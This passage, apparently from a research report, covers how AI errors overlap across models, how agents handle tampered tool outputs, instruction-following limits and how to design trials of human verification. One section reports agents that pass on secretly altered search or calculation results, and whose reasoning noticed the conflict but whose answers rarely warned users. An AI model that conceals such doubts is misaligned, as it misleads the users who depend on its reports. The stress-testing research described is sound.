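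Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With 20% for both checkers, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*:

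| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on true and false statements. When the models answered in text, their mistakes had an average correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation, the checkers in this example would miss twice as many errors as independent checkers.

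A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple programs that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker may reduce errors more than choosing a different one. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the errors that get through from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates from 20% to 15% cuts them to 6.8%.

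### How far do models' errors overlap?

Other measurements also show a large overlap in models' errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

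Adding more AI checkers helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as two independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the main set, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

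That objection doesn't apply to mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition problems. All of them failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. The models are from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably solve some of the 17, but better models can still share mistakes.

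In most of these tests, the models had to recall or work out the answer. A model checking a citation can read the source, so gaps in its knowledge should matter less. The study of Colombian law likewise concludes that reliability must come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. None of these studies measured how much the models' errors overlap when both can read the source.

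Developers can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts only the false statement is as consistent as one that accepts only the true statement, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a model's answers are right.

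An ordinary program is usually the better choice for any check it can do. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. An AI judge found that 65.7% of the answers followed all ten, while a program that checked each instruction put the figure at 21.3%.

### Telling agents to check their tools

Agents also act on output from other software, such as search results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested what agents do when that output is wrong. They gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second AI agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for calculations. They then secretly altered the results, so that a search might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

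The agents passed on plausible false information in 68.0% of cases with the search tool, 40.1% with the summaries and 35.5% with the calculations. Not knowing the answer does not fully explain this, because the models still gave the false search result for 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without a tool. In a smaller test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false search results.

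Here too, models expressed doubt about results but still relied on them. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in roughly nine cases out of ten and the correct number in about two thirds or more. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning to the user.

Yang and colleagues then added one instruction to the prompts of six models: three from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano), plus Qwen3-30B, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-31B. These are smaller models than the leading ones of late 2026. The instructions were, in short:

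- Compare: set the tool's result against what you already know and the terms of the task.
- Verify: if they conflict, run one different search or calculation to look for independent evidence.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, tell the user what the competing claims are and which you used.

In the table, "false" is how often agents adopted an altered result, and "accuracy" is how often they were right when the tool worked properly.

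| Instruction | Search: false | Search: accuracy | Summaries: false | Summaries: accuracy | Code: false | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the verify instruction as a starting point because it reduced the adoption of false results without making agents reject good ones. But the improvement was modest. Agents still adopted 70% of the false search results, a drop of 5.4 percentage points, or 4.0 when the comparison is limited to the same questions.

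The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With the verify instruction, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but its adoption of false search results did not fall. Qwen3-30B accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lost in searches with the compare instruction, dropping from 90.7% to 71.5%. A developer therefore has to test an instruction on the model that will receive it, using both correct and false results.

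In the experiment, the code tool altered every number it printed, so a second calculation could reveal a conflict but not the right answer. The verify instruction might work better for an agent with access to a reliable second source.

### What happens as rules multiply?

If one instruction helps a little, a developer may be tempted to add fifty. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested the effect in July 2026 by asking five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. The rules covered matters a program could check, such as the number of words, the first word, and words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule:

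| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer list offers more chances to break a rule. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of ten, and its lapses were independent, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴ ≈ 0.77). Only 23.8% were, so the model also seems to have followed each rule less reliably. Presenting the rules as bullet points, a table or plain text made no consistent difference.

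The results look better when each rule is scored separately. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-analysed the results and found that every model included at least 92% when given only ten. The right measure depends on the job. A report that follows 38 of 40 style rules is fine, but a payment that breaks one of 40 security rules may not be.

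Repeating the rules can help models follow them. In a 2024 experiment that Kutomanov summarises, models received up to six requirements over a long conversation and gradually stopped meeting some of them. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. This is similar to advising people to put a rule where the work happens, but the reason is different, since the models also had trouble finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

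All these figures will soon be out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, reports that the failures it documented in March 2026 had largely disappeared about a month later, so its researchers had to write harder cases. The decline Eliav found will probably hold true for longer than the exact number of rules at which it starts.

### Instruction files for coding agents

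The most common rule lists for AI are instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of the two in 26.3% of 22,854 popular software projects in October.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files improve the agents' work. They ran four agents, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on real programming tasks with and without a file. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and AI-written files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs by around 20% or more. The agents followed the instructions and often explored and tested more as a result, but they did not solve many more tasks.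 Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only necessary instructions that the project's general documentation lacks.

This doesn't prove that such files are useless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar research that found no measurable improvement but could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. A file may also help in ways that a count of solved tasks doesn't measure, such as making an agent follow a company's naming rules.

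*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether an agent follows an instruction more often when the configuration file is short. It used 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, mostly running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The files ranged from 25 to 500 lines, and each told the agent to begin every function, a self-contained piece of code, with a particular comment. Neither the file's length nor the instruction's position in it had a detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 15 percentage points, but had only a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 10.

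Compliance fell during a session. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it added the comment dropped by about 5.6% on average, although the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, developers should check the end of a long session as well as the beginning.

McMillan and Eliav measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Eliav's rules all applied to the same short essay, and one lapse counted as failure. McMillan measured compliance with a single, easy rule surrounded by other text. Together, the results suggest that the number of rules an agent must follow at once matters more than the length of the file, though no experiment here varied the two separately.

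A short file can also do harm. Dhuri's had only 278 words, but one rule required agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, while another required them to do exactly what the task specified. The tasks didn't specify the safeguard. Three agents left it out, and their scores on the hidden tests hardly changed. Codex CLI added it, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. A person might have asked which rule took priority. Anyone writing such a file can check for conflicting rules and state which takes priority.

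An AI agent is not guaranteed to follow its instruction file, so the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises putting any instruction that must hold into a permission rule or a hook, a program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. A consulting firm, for example, could keep its preferred spelling in the instruction file and use a hook to look up every citation before the agent can deliver a report. The hook would also block reports that cite real but obscure books, and someone would then have to find those books.

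## How can one tell whether an intervention works?

A company can easily count how often staff complete a verification pause, but that doesn't show whether fewer errors get through. Measuring this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody records an error that everyone missed. Researchers get around this by planting errors in the outputs, so they know in advance which ones are wrong.

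### The basic design

Suppose a consulting firm wants to test a pause that asks reviewers to look up the citations in AI-written summaries. It could do this in five steps:

1. Check 200 summaries thoroughly and correct any mistakes.
2. Put one known error into each of 100 summaries and leave the other 100 correct.
3. Assign reviewers at random to work with or without the pause.
4. Record whether each reviewer accepts or rejects each summary.
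5. Remove the seeded errors before any summary reaches a client.

Random assignment stops careful reviewers from choosing the pause more often and making it look effective.

Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Error caught | Overreliance |
| Output is right | Underreliance | Correct acceptance |

An experiment that seeds an error into every output can't measure how often people reject correct ones, so a pause that made people reject everything would look perfect. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a test of how well people work with AI and warn that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. Their test therefore also includes surprising but true statements, which people must leave alone to pass.

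In another design, people answer first and then see the AI's answer, and researchers record whether they switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this doesn't measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. Answering first is also a cognitive forcing function, so people may be more careful in such an experiment than they would be at work.

### Suspicion or better judgement?

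Imagine that the firm's test gives these results:

| | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40% | 60% |
| Right outputs rejected | 10% | 25% |

Overreliance has fallen from 60% to 40%, but reviewers now also reject two and a half times as many correct outputs. Either they have become better at recognising errors, or they are just more suspicious of all output.

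Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate the two. It assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer rejects those above a certain threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers:

- Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right outputs arouse, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart.
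- The criterion, *c*, describes the threshold. A positive value means that the reviewer tends to accept outputs, and a negative value means that they tend to reject them.

If *H* is the share of wrong outputs rejected and *F* the share of right outputs rejected, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. (Spreadsheets have a function for this.) In the example:

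| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pause | −0.253 | −1.282 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| With the pause | 0.253 | −0.674 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The criterion has dropped sharply but sensitivity has not improved, which means reviewers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they had kept their original sensitivity and only lowered their criterion until they caught 60% of the errors, they would have rejected about 22% of the right outputs instead of 25%.

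The small fall in sensitivity could be chance. If each group made 100 independent judgements of wrong outputs and 100 of right ones, the 95% margin of error on the change in *d′* would be about 0.55, so the pause might have made people moderately better or worse at spotting errors. The change in the criterion, 0.56, would be well outside its margin of about 0.28. A fairly small experiment can therefore show that people have become warier without showing whether their judgement has improved.

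Overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two systems can produce equally accurate decisions while shifting how much evidence people require. As with hedges and forcing functions, the effect on accuracy also depends on how many outputs are wrong:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy without the pause | Accuracy with the pause |
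|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 73.5% |

An experiment in which half the outputs were wrong would therefore make the pause look helpful even if it lowered accuracy at work.

The formulas fail when someone catches every error or none, because *z* is then infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total. A reviewer who catches all five seeded errors then scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

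### When is extra suspicion worth having?

The pause may still be worthwhile. It catches 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs and rejects 15 more of every 100 right ones. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *M* the cost of missing an error and *R* the cost of rejecting a right output. Leaving aside the time the pause takes, it pays when

0.20 × *q* × *M* > 0.15 × (1 − *q*) × *R*.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | How many times *R* a missed error must cost |
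|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 6.75 |
| 5% | 14.25 |
| 2% | 36.75 |

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and each correct output that is rejected needs a $10 recheck. The extra suspicion is then worthwhile if a missed error would cost more than about $370, which is likely for a client report but unlikely for the minutes of a team meeting.

Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold. In simplified form, a reviewer should reject an output when its warning signs are at least β* times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one, where

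β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (*R* ÷ *M*).

The reviewers in the example behaved as if this number were about 2.2 without the pause and 1.2 with it. If a tenth of outputs are wrong, a threshold of 2.2 is best when missing an error is about four times as bad as rejecting a correct output, and 1.2 is best when it is about seven times as bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that a tendency to accept advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are and can hurt them when it is less accurate.

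A firm that only wants reviewers to be more suspicious may have a simpler option, such as telling them to send back anything they doubt. It should compare the verification pause with that instruction as well as with no intervention.

### What to measure besides the decision

A reviewer who rejects a summary may have found the false citation or may just have disliked the style. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring scepticism and verification separately from reliance, partly by recording what people do. Each record has its own weakness:

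| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Whether the person tried to verify the output | They may not have read the page |
| Edits made | Whether they changed the seeded error | Most edits may concern style |
| Time spent | Whether they had time to check | A long time may mean an interruption |
| Confidence | Whether they know when they might be wrong | People can be confident in wrong answers |
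| Questions about the finished work | Whether they know what they sent | They may understand a false claim and still believe it |

The amount of editing clinicians do on AI-drafted replies to patients doesn't show whether they caught the errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Researchers often measured this by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. But when Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts in a 2025 study, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Researchers should therefore record whether an edit removed the error, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave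 the wrong advice in place.

Completion time is an equally ambiguous measure. Peh and colleagues record it but leave it out of the score, because people who send the AI's output unread always finish first.

They also switch off the AI after people submit their work, then ask those people questions about it. An answer counts as correct if it describes what the work says, even if the work is wrong. This distinguishes people who misjudged a claim from people who never read it. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

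User satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Blanchard and colleagues note that in the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Mouse and keyboard traces

Software can record some of this behaviour while people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether mouse and keyboard activity reveals overreliance. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. Participants could also use a search engine, and had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

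- Rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
- Summarise a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts.
- Plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot offered 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

In the summary and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of false details that remained in the participant's final text. In the ranking task, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

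A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and idle time. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar ones. It found 154 groups, of which they kept the 54 whose link with overreliance also held for data they had set aside. They then interpreted the typical segments and identified five patterns:

| Pattern | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
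|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times, sometimes editing the text afterwards |
| Reading the task (summary and trip) | Did not show this pattern | Scrolled through the task at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
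| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Moved to particular places and changed the wording |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused for a long time, then asked the chatbot more questions | Did not show this pattern |

The hesitation pattern suggests that a long pause is not a reliable sign of care. Participants who showed it suspected a mistake but asked the chatbot about it instead of using the search engine. One reported disagreeing with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

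Copying and overreliance are linked partly because of how the researchers measured overreliance. A person who pastes a whole itinerary also pastes its false prices, and the researchers counted those as overreliance. Every segment of a recording also carried the person's score for the whole task, so the study can't show that a particular action led to a particular mistake. The hesitation pattern came from just nine people.

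Liu and colleagues propose using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly, but say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. An employer shouldn't use the patterns to judge individual staff, because a fast worker who pastes a correct paragraph and a careless one who pastes a false paragraph produce the same pattern.

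### Trials at work

An experiment lasting an hour can't show how people respond to a verification pause after six months of using it. A field trial can, but keeping the groups separate is harder. If half the people in an office see a prompt to open every source, they may mention it to the other half. A firm can avoid this by assigning whole teams at random.

Managers may refuse to withhold a promising measure from half the staff. They can instead introduce it in stages and draw lots for the order:

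| Teams | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| B | No pause | No pause | Pause | Pause |
| C | No pause | No pause | No pause | Pause |

This is a stepped-wedge design. In each period before October, the teams still waiting to start the pause show what would have happened without it. If errors reaching clients fell from 4% to 2% in the teams with the pause and from 4% to 2.5% in the teams without it, the pause would account for only half a percentage point of the drop. Researchers used a modified version of this design to detect the background trend in England's central-line programme.

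The design is weak at measuring habituation because no comparison group remains once the last team has joined. A later rise in errors could mean that people have stopped paying attention or that the work has become harder. The firm could keep a few teams without the pause for the whole trial, or later switch it off in some randomly chosen teams. In either case, it should compare the groups after a week, several months and a year.

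Someone also has to find the errors that got through. The best method is to have people check a random sample of finished work without knowing which team produced it. An automatic count, such as the hospitals' retract-and-reorder measure, takes much less work, but Garrod and colleagues note that this measure identifies only wrong-patient orders.

The firm should write down its main outcome and method of analysis before it sees the results. It should also state whether higher or lower values are better, because unclear coding can be confusing, as the conflicting analyses in Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI plans show.

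### How many outputs does a trial need?

Suppose 2% of finished outputs contain an error and the firm hopes to halve that to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of outputs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.01, this gives about 2,300 outputs per group.

That figure assumes that every output is independent of the others. But a careless reviewer lets through many errors and a careful one few, so 50 outputs from one person provide less information than 50 from different people. To allow for this, multiply *n* by

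1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of outputs per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With 50 outputs each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45 and the trial needs about 8,000 outputs per group.

| Outputs per reviewer | Outputs per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 226 |
| 50 | 8,000 | 160 |
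| 200 | 25,300 | 127 |

Having the same reviewers check more outputs soon stops helping. Even if each reviewer checked thousands, the firm would still need about 116 reviewers in each group. If it assigned whole teams instead of individuals, it would also have to account for similarities within teams, which could increase the number of reviewers needed.

Checking 16,000 outputs at five minutes each would also take more than 1,300 hours. Few firms could spare that much time, so a workplace trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one.

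Seeded errors make the test much easier to run, because nobody has to search for them. To detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 60%, the firm needs only about 95 seeded errors per group if they are independent. With five errors per reviewer and the same correlation, it needs about 23 reviewers per group. It would also need roughly as many correct outputs to detect the rise in needless rejections. Seeding is worthwhile only if people treat seeded errors much as they treat real ones.

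### Are seeded errors like real ones?

Errors are often much more frequent when the AI's suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

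The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the system was simulated. The figures could be too high or too low. Radiologists had more reason to doubt a system that was wrong 30% of the time than one that is nearly always right, but they also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes.

Seeded errors can also be too easy to spot. Peh and colleagues first tried to create one by instructing a current AI model to state a falsehood about the material. The model refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. Now the model writes a correct draft, and a program inserts the error. They also copy types of error that other studies found to be common in AI summaries, such as unsupported additions and missing facts.

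In another of their tests, the model corrected every planted error in a draft in all 15 runs when it also had the source. An experiment on human checking therefore has to control whether participants can paste the draft into another chatbot. Errors a model finds so easily may also differ from those it makes itself and fails to notice.

A firm could instead collect real errors from its past work and put them into similar documents. These errors would at least look natural, but the collection would contain only those that somebody eventually noticed, so the hardest to spot would be missing.

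### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags or tumours in scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer can raise the share missed from 10% to 30–40%.

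A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications compared searches in which 1–30% of the images contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies tended to find smaller effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

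Rarity also affects how thoroughly people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

Some of this shift is sensible. If missed errors and needless rejections are equally bad, the best threshold, β*, should rise from 1 to 49 when the share of wrong outputs falls from 50% to 2%. A person who became less suspicious would then make fewer mistakes overall. The shift does harm when a missed error is far worse than a needless rejection, as with a bomb or a wrong drug dose.

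These studies didn't test reading AI text, which is different from searching an image. But if the effect carries over, an experiment in which half the outputs are wrong will overstate how many errors people catch at work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking could become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate, because reviewers miss more of the few errors that remain. A second reviewer might help less than expected, because people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias and so tend to miss the same ones (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

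Feedback may not solve the problem either. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, immediate feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback and payment together helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but half of the AI's answers were faulty. An employee who is told a hundred times in a row that the AI was right may well stop checking.

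### Test images at airports

Airports use planted errors every day. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener straight afterwards that the threat was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system is meant to make threats less rare, provide feedback and measure performance. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the test images must take remedial training and pass an exam before they return to work.

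Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate a sample of 600 of the images for realism. After adjusting the sample to match the airport's usual mix, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

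Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the test images. Even if they caught all of the 34% that were unrealistic because those looked odd, they still caught about 82% of the rest (0.34 × 100 + 0.66 × 82 ≈ 88), so the flaws alone can't explain most of the high score. Still, test images don't show how screeners would handle a carefully hidden real threat. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%, but these come from a different kind of evidence and aren't directly comparable.

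The score also measures only the hit rate, the share of planted threats that screeners catch. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100%, so an airport has to count the harmless bags each screener stops as well.

Planting targets may itself help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. In some blocks, they mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback after each. In an experiment with 32 people, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone.

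When participants searched for both a T and an O but researchers planted only one of the letters, participants got better at finding that letter but not the other. A firm that plants only invented citations might therefore train its staff to find them but leave staff just as likely to miss a wrong figure.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less encouraging results. In Australian breast screening, two people examine each scan. Chen and Howe tested whether one person could do as well by spending the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with artificial images resembling tumours, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same. Chen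 and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. False alarms were rare in Becker's experiments, at around 1%. If the students had become more willing to report a target without searching any better, false alarms would have risen to about 1.8%, a rise that an experiment with 32 people could easily miss. However, eye tracking supports the view that they searched better, because the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Chen and Howe's experiments were also small, and each began with 14 observers.

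An office could test its reviewers by planting known errors in AI output. If 1% of its outputs are wrong, adding one planted error for every 20 real outputs would raise the error rate reviewers see to nearly 6% and give them about 5% more to read. The errors should vary in type, and a program should stop any that reviewers miss from leaving the office. The office should also plant some outputs that look odd but are correct, so that it notices if reviewers start rejecting everything unusual.
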